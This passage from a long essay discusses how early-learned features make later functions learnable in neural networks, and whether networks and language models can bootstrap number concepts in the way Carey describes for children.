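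These theorems are about what some setting of the weights can do, and they don't guarantee that training will find that setting. The weights also stay the same while the model writes, so the extra power comes from having more steps and somewhere to store the results. A person with a pencil can multiply numbers too long to multiply in their head for much the same reason. Training still has to teach the model which intermediate results are worth writing down, but the programmer has already made the longer computations possible by letting the model read its own output.

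## How early features change what a network can learn next

A network may never learn a function even though some setting of its weights computes it. A function is learnable if the learning process can reach it from the given data with a feasible amount of computation. Training doesn't change which functions the network can represent, but it can change which ones are learnable, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. Learning one feature early can therefore make it possible to learn another that training couldn't have found directly from the random starting weights.

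Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained the same network on two tasks. The inputs were thirty numbers, each +1 or −1 at random. In one task, the correct output was the product of ten particular inputs. In the other, it was a sum of ten terms that built up to the same product:

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \cdots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$$

The network learned the sum almost perfectly but made no real progress on the product alone.

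The network was large enough to compute the product of ten such inputs, so limited expressive power can't explain the failure. The product depends only on the inputs' total, which has eleven possible values from −10 to 10, and it changes sign each time the total rises by 2. Plotting the product against the total and joining the points gives a zigzag with ten straight pieces, which ten rectified units can compute. This network had five layers of 40 units.

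The examples also contained enough information to identify the right product. There are 30,045,015 ways to choose ten inputs from thirty. If a learner listed all the possible products and crossed out those that gave a wrong answer, each example would eliminate about half of the remaining wrong ones. After about 35 examples, the right product would almost certainly be the only one left. The learner in Fodor's argument works this way, but gradient descent doesn't use such a list. It depends on evidence from the examples that a small change to the current weights would reduce the error.

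### How one term leads to the next

The table uses a version with three inputs to show where this evidence comes from. It gives the average correct output when some inputs are known and the others are random.

| What is known | Average of $x_1x_2x_3$ | Average of $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = 1$ | 0 | 2 |
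| $x_1 = 1,\ x_2 = -1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$ | 1 | 3 |

No input helps predict the lone product until all three are known. For the sum, $x_1$ helps by itself, and $x_2$ helps only once $x_1$ is known.

Gradient descent runs into the same difference. Suppose a hidden unit has weights $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ on the three inputs, all starting at zero, and contributes $a\,\sigma(u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3)$ to the output, where $\sigma$ is the function the unit runs and $a$ is its outgoing weight. If $f(x)$ is the correct output and the network's own output is still close to zero, training changes $u_i$ at a rate proportional to

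$$a\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\sigma'(u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3)\,x_i\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$. At the start the slope is the same for every input, so the rate depends only on the average of $f(x)\,x_i$. For the lone product this average is zero for all three inputs. For instance, $x_1x_2x_3$ times $x_1$ is $x_2x_3$, which is $+1$ as often as $-1$. All three weights therefore stay at zero.

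For the sum, the average of $f(x)\,x_1$ is 1, so $u_1$ starts to grow. The slope then varies with $x_1$, which makes the term $x_1x_2$ affect $u_2$. Once $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both nonzero, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ affects $u_3$. To a first approximation, the weights grow at the rates

$$\dot u_1 \approx a\,\sigma'(0), \qquad \dot u_2 \approx a\,\sigma''(0)\,u_1, \qquad \dot u_3 \approx a\,\sigma'''(0)\,u_1u_2$$

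If $a$ and the three derivatives of $\sigma$ all equal 1, then after a short time $t$ the weights are $t$, $t^2/2$ and $t^4/8$. At $t = 0.1$ they are 0.1, 0.005 and 0.0000125. The later weights are smaller because each one can grow only once the weights before it have grown.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) turned this into a theorem. A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The three-term sum has the property, and so does $x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_1x_2x_3x_4$. But $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ lacks it, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ first appear in the same term, and the weight on each can't grow until the other's does.

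The theorem applies under fairly narrow conditions. The inputs are $d$ independent random choices of $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct output depends on a small, fixed number of them. The network has one very wide hidden layer with small random weights, it sees each example only once, and the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$. Under these conditions, the network can't learn a function to arbitrary accuracy unless the function has the property, and it can learn almost every function that does. The exceptions include $x_1+x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_4$, whose symmetry prevents the weights from separating.

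The positive half of the theorem also relies on convenient choices, such as training the hidden layer before the output layer. The theorem doesn't rule out learning the lone product from many more examples, since real starting weights aren't exactly zero and give a faint signal. But changing the features clearly matters. A method that only reweights a fixed set of features needs at least on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn either three-input function, while the network needs on the order of $d$ to learn the sum.

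Easier tasks can also supply the missing steps. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), networks received 64 random bits and had to say whether a group of sixteen contained an odd number of 1s. When the training data also included the same question about each of the four smaller groups that made up the sixteen, 27 of 40 networks learned the large task within two billion examples. None of the 40 did when trained only on the large task. The researchers suggest that the first hidden layer works out the four small answers and the second combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded.

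Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and networks can learn many practical skills from narrow data. Still, the experiment cleanly separates learnability from expressive power, because the architecture was the same in both conditions and only the examples differed. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) similarly finds that, for models rewarded only for correct final answers, learnability depends on both the problem's structure and the model that training starts from.

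### Data built in layers

Photographs and sentences aren't sums of products, so Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed artificial data that resemble them more closely. Their Random Hierarchy Model starts with a class, such as "portrait", and replaces it with a short string of high-level features, such as a face and a background. It then replaces each feature with a string of lower-level ones, and repeats this down to the bottom row. The network is given only the bottom row and the class. Each class or feature has several alternative strings, called synonyms, and no string stands for more than one class or feature. A program chooses these replacement rules at random and then keeps them fixed.

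| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $n_c$ | Number of classes | 8 |
| $v$ | Number of different features at each level | 8 |
| $m$ | Number of synonyms for each class or feature | 8 |
| $s$ | Number of features in each string | 2 |
| $L$ | Number of levels of rules | 3 |
| $d = s^L$ | Length of the bottom row | 8 |

With these numbers, generating one example takes one choice at the top, two at the next level and four at the last, for a total of seven choices among eight synonyms. The number of possible examples is therefore

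$$P_{\max} = n_c\,m^{(d-1)/(s-1)} = 8 \times 8^7 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

Networks with more layers than the data have levels needed far fewer. Their test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing after roughly

$$P^* \approx n_c\,m^L = 8 \times 8^3 = 4{,}096$$

examples. Networks with one hidden layer, which Cagnetta and colleagues tested on two-level data, needed a number proportional to $P_{\max}$. If that also holds for three levels, even a tenth of the possible examples would be about 1.7 million. Depth therefore reduces the number of examples a network needs, as well as the number of units it needs to compute certain functions.

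To find out what the hidden layers represent, the researchers replaced strings in the bottom row with their synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed. The changes were large with few training examples, but with around $P^*$ examples they fell close to zero from the second layer onwards. Activations in later layers also barely changed when higher-level synonyms were swapped. The hidden layers had come to represent which feature was present, regardless of the string that expressed it.

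Since the rules are random, a given string appears more often in some classes than in others. Its synonyms share this pattern, which is how the networks can discover them. For large $m$, the typical size of these differences, relative to the average, is about $\sqrt{mv/m^L}$, while the random error from having only $P$ examples is about $\sqrt{n_cmv/P}$. The two are equal when $P = n_cm^L$. In the example, the differences are about 0.35. With 410 examples, the random error is about 1.1, which hides the differences, but with 4,096 it falls to 0.35.

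When Cagnetta and colleagues chose the rules so that every string was equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of the possible examples. The rules still determined the class and the architecture still matched the hierarchy, but the networks no longer had early evidence about the lowest level. Deep networks also needed enormous numbers of examples when the researchers set them up so that training barely changed their hidden features.

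This is good evidence that intermediate features make the whole task learnable. It's weaker evidence for a sequence of stages, because the networks became insensitive to synonyms at every level at about the same number of examples. It's also uncertain how closely the model matches real data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms gives an estimate of roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks need a number in that range, but the range is wide and nobody has measured how many synonyms photographs have.

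Later work has made the data more like language, where some rules apply much more often than others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, cite a 2025 paper by Cagnetta and others showing that the frequencies of rules affect learning curves differently for classification and for predicting the next token. Their own theory treats training as the acquisition of separate reusable computations. If $I$ is the set of computations a network already has, the time it takes to acquire another one, $q$, is roughly

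$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q}$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that require $q$ and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard $q$ is to learn given $I$. For instance, $x^8$ is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, because squaring three times gives $x^8$.

The formula implies that a network may skip the early step if the later one is in high enough demand. Minniti and colleagues confirmed this with logical tasks in which each "child" answer was defined partly by a "parent" answer. The networks learned the parents first when questions about children were 1.1 times as common as questions about parents, but learned most of the children first when they were five times as common. How functions are defined therefore doesn't fix the order in which a network learns them. The researchers also trained a language-model architecture to turn numerals into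 English number names, and it learned the task's apparent components in a way consistent with the theory.

### Features in language models during training

Developers of some language models have released copies saved at many points in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 copies of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. They analysed a middle layer with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for all the copies. Each feature has a separate direction in each copy, and the length of that direction indicates how strongly the feature is present.

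| Training step | What the crosscoders found |
|---|---|
| 0 | Some features that respond to particular tokens |
| Around 1,000 | Most other features begin to form |
| 1,000–5,000 | Features that respond to the previous token |
| Mostly 10,000–100,000 | Features that help to continue a repeated sequence, and features that depend on the wider context |

The features at step 0 show that a random network can distinguish tokens before training. Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. Features rated more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

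In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found a similar progression in three models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia's accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The features that contributed most early on included detectors for fragments such as "-ans", while later ones responded to whole groups of words, such as plural nouns for people. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features for single languages gave way to features that several languages shared, though Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of them.

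Neither study shows that the complex features depended on the simple ones. Both teams tested whether features contributed to a task, and Ge and colleagues could disrupt the model's performance by removing a few dozen of them. These tests link features to the model's answers, not early features to later ones. Bayazit and colleagues add that their method of estimating contributions doesn't strictly guarantee causation. Even clearly complex features might arrive later because they are rarer or harder to learn, without depending on the simple ones.

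The same problem affects *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studied whole skills. It tested models from four families on simple tasks, such as changing "write" to "writing", and on tasks that chain them, such as changing "write" to "WRITING". The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.81. In 54 of 76 cases, they reached that accuracy on the chained task no earlier than on its components. In 19 cases they reached it on the chained task before one component, and in three before both.

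We would expect most of this order even if learning one task never helped with another. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the chain right only 64% of the time. To reach 80% on the chain, it needs about 89% on each step. Liu and colleagues caution that the dependencies come from their task design and that the models may not share them.

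### Experiments that interfere with training

Stronger evidence comes from preventing an early feature from forming and seeing what then fails to develop. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. During normal training, parts of BERT suddenly begin to connect words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When the researchers penalised these connections throughout training, the later improvement didn't happen.

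This shows that BERT's grammatical ability depends on the connections. But the penalty was still in force at the end, so we can't tell whether the model needed them to learn or only to answer. Suppressing the connections for just the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, apparently because they compete with another useful strategy, but suppressing them for too long did lasting damage.

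In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened more precisely on small transformers. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model now reads "A", the head predicts "B". It relies on a component in an earlier layer that records which token came before each position. Neither part seems to be much use without the other, which is consistent with how the models stayed at 50% accuracy before improving suddenly.

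Singh and colleagues identified three smaller circuits by holding selected activations at chosen values throughout training. These circuits develop smoothly, and their interaction drives the sudden change. The experiment is the best evidence here that parts of a circuit affect how other parts form, but it used two-layer models trained on artificial sequences. In a larger model, a component's function may change during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a model with 160 million parameters in which a set of attention heads made the model's answers worse early in training and better later.

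### What Carey and Fodor can each accept

These results fit Carey's account of number, in which a child who has learned "one" to "four" can learn something from the count list that a younger child can't, although both hear the same words. The staircase is an exact case of this, because the network can learn nothing from $x_2$ until it has begun to use $x_1$. The network doesn't need to represent the later terms in advance for this to happen.

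A follower of Fodor can also accept all of this. Abbe and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, learnability depends on whether training can reach suitable weights from its starting point. On a Fodorian reading, early features only affect which of the available functions the network ends up with.

The later features in these examples are also definable combinations. The term $x_1x_2x_3$ is the product of $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$, and a high-level feature in the Random Hierarchy Model is a list of alternative strings, like a longer version of SMALL OR RED. Carey would need an early feature that makes a later one learnable without being part of what the later one represents, in the way that a baby's preference for face-like patterns helps it learn to recognise John.

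But a defender of Fodor has to concede that the function class is a poor description of the options open to the network at any moment. Those options depend on the network's current features, and they grow as it learns. If training simply tested the hypotheses that the network can express, learning the product of ten inputs would take about 35 examples, but training actually fails.

BERT's grammatical connections may be the kind of case Carey needs, since connecting a verb to its object isn't obviously part of what any later feature represents. To test this, researchers could let the connections form, wait for the later abilities to appear, and then remove the connections while training continues. If the abilities survived or the model soon recovered them by other means, the connections would have helped the model learn those abilities without defining them.

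## How far networks follow the steps of bootstrapping

One feature can make another easier to learn without anything like bootstrapping taking place. Bootstrapping, as Carey describes it, has five components, and a curve detector lacks most of them:

| Component | A child learning "seven" | A curve detector | A number word in a model trained only on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder symbols | The memorised count list | None | Arguably every word, early in training |
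| Partial interpretation | Stored sets give meanings to "one" to "four" | None | No earlier system to supply it |
| Alignment | Order of the words with sets that grow by one | None | Possible only if the model develops a separate way to represent quantity |
| Inductive leap | The next word means one more | None | Small networks have mostly failed tests of it |
| New conceptual role | Counting, then arithmetic | Input to units for circles and spirals | Arithmetic, dates, prices and much else |

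### Curve detectors and the easy route

Nothing in InceptionV1's training corresponds to a placeholder. A child keeps the order of her count list while its words gain meaning. The untrained unit that will later stand for curves already has connections to other units, but training overwrites its random weights, and with them its early relations to those units. Training also has no step like the leap the child makes when she guesses what "five" means without a stored set for it. The curve detector responds to curves in new photographs, but curves were common in its training data.

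InceptionV1's curve detector is closer to the indigo bunting's star map, a new primitive acquired by one of Carey's easy routes, since neither depends on symbols or rival hypotheses. But the bunting was already set up to use a star map before it learned one, whereas InceptionV1's later layers learned to use curves while its earlier layers were learning to detect them. Gradient descent also isn't specialised for curves the way the bunting's learning mechanism is for finding north. The curve detector doesn't fit neatly into Carey's easy routes or her hard one, because it had neither a predetermined use nor a placeholder.

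### Words as placeholders

A language model looks like a better match. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which is random at first. Training on text adjusts these vectors to help the model predict the next token. A model trained only on text therefore learns "seven" entirely through its relations to other words.

Some researchers think that such relations are enough for meaning. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, argue that a vector means what it does because of its role in a larger computation. They illustrate the idea with a computer that has whole numbers but no fractions. A programmer can store $a/b$ as the pair $(a,b)$ and define addition and multiplication by

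$$(a,b)+(c,d)=(ad+cb,\ bd) \qquad (a,b)\times(c,d)=(ac,\ bd)$$

Adding $(1,2)$ to $(1,3)$ then gives $(5,6)$, which is correct for a half plus a third. The first number in a pair is a numerator only because of how the two rules treat it. In the same way, they suggest, people understand "postage stamp" largely through its relations to letters, delivery and payment, and words in language models arguably have this kind of meaning.

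A language model trained only on text learns how words relate to one another. This fits the start of bootstrapping well, since a two-year-old's "six" means little more than the word after "five", but it fits the later steps less well. If relations among words are enough for meaning, the model's words already have their meanings and bootstrapping has nothing to add. If they aren't enough, more text only supplies more relations of the same kind. The child's words change in meaning because she connects them to representations of sets that she had before she could talk. The model has no separate earlier system to connect its words to, because all its representations come from the same training on the same text.

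I don't think this objection is decisive. Alignment depends on the two structures being distinct, and a model could develop both during training. Text contains things to count, such as the letters in a word or the items on a list, so a model might learn to track quantities separately from learning how people use number words. Models that take in pictures have an even clearer candidate for the second structure. But these possibilities show only that alignment could happen, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

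### A symbol for zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) designed a test with Fodor's argument and Carey's reply in mind. They trained language models on 10,000 sums, such as 4+9−8+8=13, that never had zero as a number in the question or as the answer. The digit 0 still appeared in answers such as 10 and 20. In training, therefore, 0 was only a mark that distinguishes 10 from 1, much as the Babylonians used a mark to distinguish 3601 from 61 without treating it as a number. The researchers then tested the models on sums such as 3−3 and 2+6+0.

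None of the models could do these sums without seeing examples of them. The largest model in the main experiment had 124 million parameters. Some models had first learned to predict English text with digits and mathematical symbols removed, but this helped only once the training data included a few sums with zero. With 64 of them, a model that had learned English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, it needed about half as many examples as a model that had not.

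The failure isn't surprising, since people took more than 2,400 years to get from the Babylonian mark to a formal definition of zero. We also can't infer much from it about today's much larger models. The benefit of learning English is more interesting for Carey's account, but it isn't an inductive leap, because the extra examples showed the models what zero does.

Zeng and colleagues ran the same test on each of the other digits, withholding them one at a time. For example, 5 might appear in training only in answers such as 15, and the model would then have to use it as a number by itself. The models did much better at this, especially with digits in the middle of the range. The researchers suggest that a model can place 5 between 4 and 6 but has more trouble with a digit at either end. Alex the parrot, by contrast, worked out "seven" and "eight" when both were larger than any number he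 knew.

### Counting past the training range

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) tested small networks on a version of the child's leap beyond the numbers whose meanings she has learned. Each network received a row of identical letters and had to give the running count at each letter. It trained on rows of at most 50 letters and was then tested on counting from 51 to 100.

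In the condition closest to a child's situation, transformers with two or four layers also learned to recite the numbers up to 100. They recited the list perfectly but got none of the counts above 50 right, even though many had learned to count to 50 without a mistake. A transformer can recite by learning which number usually follows which, and this apparently didn't help it connect numbers to rows of letters.

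Chang and Bisk then changed the training so that counting could start from any number. In a row of twenty letters, for example, the count might start at 60 and end at 80. The training now covered every number up to 100, though rows still had no more than 50 letters.

| Network | Extra training | Accuracy on counts from 51 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers with 2 or 4 layers | Reciting the numbers to 100 | 0% |
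| 4-layer transformer, rotary position encoding | Counting from any starting number | 98.9% in the best of five runs; median 96.6% |
| 4-layer transformers, four other treatments of position | Counting from any starting number | 46% to 84% in the best runs |
| 1-layer recurrent networks (a simple one and an LSTM) | Counting from any starting number | 100% |

Even with rotary encoding, a way of representing each token's position in a sequence, the best transformer failed when the test rows were four times as long as the longest training rows. Training that starts from any number also removes much of what Carey's child has to guess, because it shows the network directly that one more letter takes the count from 70 to 71. The child has to infer this kind of step from the first few number words.

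The recurrent networks succeeded because of how they work. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a running state,

$$h_t=\sigma\big(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1}+W_{ih}\,x_t+b\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current item, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, and $\sigma$ is the function that each unit runs. Each new letter triggers the same update, so the network already has an operation that it can use for "one more". An earlier study, *What they do when in doubt* (2020), found that an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, can learn to count from a single training example. One example can't rule out many alternatives, so most of the knowledge must come from the architecture. A follower of Fodor would say much the same about a child who learned to count that quickly.

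### Networks that model children's stages

Other researchers have built networks to imitate children learning to count. The work closest to Carey's account is *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks* (Dulberg, Webb and Cohen, 2021), which trained networks on the give-a-number task. Each network was shown a row of 40 places, some containing objects, and had to pick a requested number of objects one at a time and then signal that it was done. It received a reward for the right number and penalties for wrong numbers and empty places.

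Before this training, a separate module had learned the sequence from 1 to 15. The researchers froze the module's weights and had it pass one number to the main network at each step, like a child reciting numbers while she picks up toys. The main network was an LSTM with an external memory that could compare the current number with earlier ones, including the number requested. It trained on requests for up to ten objects, but it could often fulfill requests for eleven to fifteen as well. All thirty copies of the network learned every number from 1 to 10. They learned the first few slowly and the rest much faster. Learning sped up at 4.4 on average, close to where children become cardinal-principle knowers.

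Networks without this memory learned more slowly and couldn't go beyond ten. Only three of thirty transformers learned to give ten. Neither the transformers nor plain LSTMs showed the sudden progress of a child. According to the review *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023), the transformers took about equally long to learn each number, while plain LSTMs took longer with each successive number.

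A separately learned list helped these networks but not Chang and Bisk's transformers, probably because the memory made it easy to compare the recited number with the requested one. The network could succeed at any number by taking one object per recited number until the two numbers matched. To test how much this match mattered, Dulberg and colleagues gave a simpler network only the objects and a score for how similar the two numbers were. This network generalized to larger numbers even better, although its progress showed no sudden change.

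This strategy doesn't require the network to represent how many objects it has taken. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that their network learned a narrow procedure and that children may go through a similar phase, which agrees with Carey and Barner's idea of a "blind procedure". The network had a placeholder list and made something like a leap. But it had no earlier system for small sets that could have given "one" to "four" their meanings, so it skipped the partial interpretation that is supposed to make the leap possible.

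Earlier models lacked other parts of the process. As Dulberg and colleagues recount, a 2018 network by Fang, McClelland and others learned the numbers in the right order but showed no sudden change, and a 2020 network by Sabathiel and others learned to give one object last, after larger numbers of objects. In *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, Gupta and Varma (2023) trained two networks to name the number that follows each number from 0 to 98. One had a separate input for every number, like a memorised list, and the other had inputs for tens and ones, like the rules for naming numbers. In the second network, the representations of neighbouring numbers were less similar when the tens digit changed, as between 29 and 30. Both networks model only the list of numbers, without any sets for the numbers to describe.

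### How Claude tracks the length of a line

Researchers trained the networks above to count, but Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to track quantity because doing so helps it predict text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so predicting the next token requires estimating whether another word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model does this. The model isn't given its tokens' character counts or the line width, but by the third line of a passage it usually predicts the breaks correctly.

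Several parts of the model together estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly speaking, they count tokens, multiply by the average length of about four characters, and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. Eight tokens into a line, for example, the estimate would start at around 32. The result activates some of ten features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters or about 45 to 65. Together the features trace a single curve through six dimensions of the model's activations, and the position on the curve gives the count. Fel and colleagues found a similar continuous representation of angle for curve detectors, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves make the comparison with curve detectors.

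The model represents the width of the line on another curve, and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens) compare the two. A simplified version uses circles. Suppose a count of $i$ characters sits at angle $i\alpha$ and a width of $k$ characters at angle $k\alpha$. If a head turns the counts by a further $\epsilon\alpha$, the match between them is

$$\cos\big(\alpha\,(i+\epsilon-k)\big)$$

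which is greatest when $k=i+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=5$, the head responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. The real model combines several heads with different offsets, because one of them alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17.

The researchers confirmed that the model uses these representations. When they replaced the activations for the actual count with the average activations for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in some computer files, could also mislead the model by drawing the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

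The model's character count seems closer to a baby's approximate magnitudes than to a child's count list. The features for larger counts cover wider ranges, as the neurons that represent number in animals do. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the count from the model's activations, it was typically off by about five characters. Wider ranges alone don't establish Weber's law, but a count list should show no widening, because each symbol is as easy to tell from its neighbours at the end of the list as at the beginning. Carey points out that the macaques who learned both dots and a list of symbols made more errors with larger sets of dots, but not with symbols later in the list.

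On this evidence, Claude's character counts are closer to approximate magnitudes than to a count list. They do resemble a count list in that turning the curve moves every count along by about the same amount. An infant's magnitudes don't provide such a fixed step. But a representation that is off by about five characters can't single out a step of exactly one.

The alignment between the two curves differs from the alignment in bootstrapping because both curves represent lengths in characters, and neither is a set of symbols that gains meaning from the other. Their role also seems to develop along with them, with no period in which the model has the symbols but can't yet use them for counting. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks and found that the curve for character counts appeared during a rapid change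 in training, just as the predictions became accurate. Removing the activations where the curve would later form had no effect early in training, but did increasing damage as the curve took shape.

Still, the study weakens the objection that a language model has nothing for its number words to align with, because Claude represents quantities that its input never states. Researchers have yet to show that a model's use of a word like "forty-two" depends on such a representation, and that connecting the two taught the model something about numbers it had not seen in use.

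### Number words and pictures

Current AI systems do advanced mathematics, so their problems with counting things in pictures don't mean they lack a use for number words. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that accept both pictures and text, and measured how many dots each could count up to with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20 (with a wide margin of error), 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for two versions of Gemini. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the models gave the exact number between 11% and 52% of the time. Models with adjustable reasoning effort ran at a low setting, so these figures aren't the best current systems can do.

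Jia and colleagues also gave the models tools that imitate what children do when they count. A model could put a numbered mark on an object, look at the marked picture, and add more marks. The marks rarely improved accuracy, and they reduced it for models that couldn't place them precisely. But they showed how the models reached their answers. When the researchers secretly removed a correct mark, Gemini 3.7 Flash marked the object again in 84% of cases, so it was using the marks to count, rather than drawing them to match a number it had already guessed.

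Some models followed the counting routine but not the principle that the order of counting doesn't change the total. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite followed instructions to count an array in the opposite direction, but its answer changed more often than when it counted twice in the same direction. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no such effect. When asked to reason in words about pictures of 80 or more dots, it sometimes tallied them row by row and was right all six times. In the other 24 cases, it added up estimates for each region, even though the task required an exact count, and was right only eight times.

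A child connects her first few number words to sets before she can do arithmetic. These models learned a great deal about number words from text, but some still connect the words poorly to what is in a picture. Jia and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which the correct count was present in a model's visual features but the model misread it when it answered. Training seems to have failed to align two structures. The models also don't acquire the counting routine from using the marks, because their weights stay the same and they start afresh with each picture.

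### An experiment that would count as bootstrapping

The existing studies each cover part of the process. To test all of it, researchers could train a network as follows:

1. One part of the network learns a list of twenty invented words in a fixed order. It never encounters the words in any other setting, so ordinary text can't reveal what they mean.
2. Another part learns about objects without using words. It can keep track of up to four individuals and compare larger sets roughly, but tests confirm that it can't tell seven things from eight.
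3. The researchers connect the two parts and teach the network to use the first four words for sets of one to four. It also practises reciting one word per object, again with no more than four objects.
4. Without any feedback, the network has to hand over larger numbers of objects, name the size of larger sets, and say which word applies when somebody adds one.

Success at the last step would correspond to the inductive leap, but a network could reach the same result in other ways. To tell which happened, the researchers would need to repeat the training, changing one thing at a time.

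| Change | What should happen if the network bootstraps | What else could explain its success |
|---|---|---|
| Put the list in a new order for every example | It no longer succeeds beyond four | The architecture can count without the list |
| Leave out the meanings of the first four words | It fails, or needs much more training | It matches a recited word to a requested word, as in Dulberg and colleagues' networks |
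| Exchange the sixth and seventh words before it learns the list | It applies each to the other's usual number | It gets the meanings from somewhere other than the list |
| Make its sense of quantity too crude to separate even five from six | It still succeeds | It attaches each new word to the next size it can distinguish |

The last change addresses a doubt that Pepperberg and Carey couldn't settle about Alex, since nobody can adjust how precisely a parrot perceives quantity.

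Researchers could also look inside the network for the new concept. Before the two parts are connected, no unit or direction should respond to sets of exactly seven. Afterwards, one should respond to seven objects of any kind, and replacing it with the unit or direction for eight should change the network's behavior in every task, as swapping Texas for California changed Claude's answer. If the network could still identify sets of seven after researchers deleted the list, the list would have helped the network acquire the concept without defining the concept.

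The hardest part would be deciding how much to build in. Infants can match small sets one to one, so a network could fairly start with that ability. Building in a recurrent state that changes in the same way with every object is more questionable, because it gives the network the step from one number to the next before it has learned any words.
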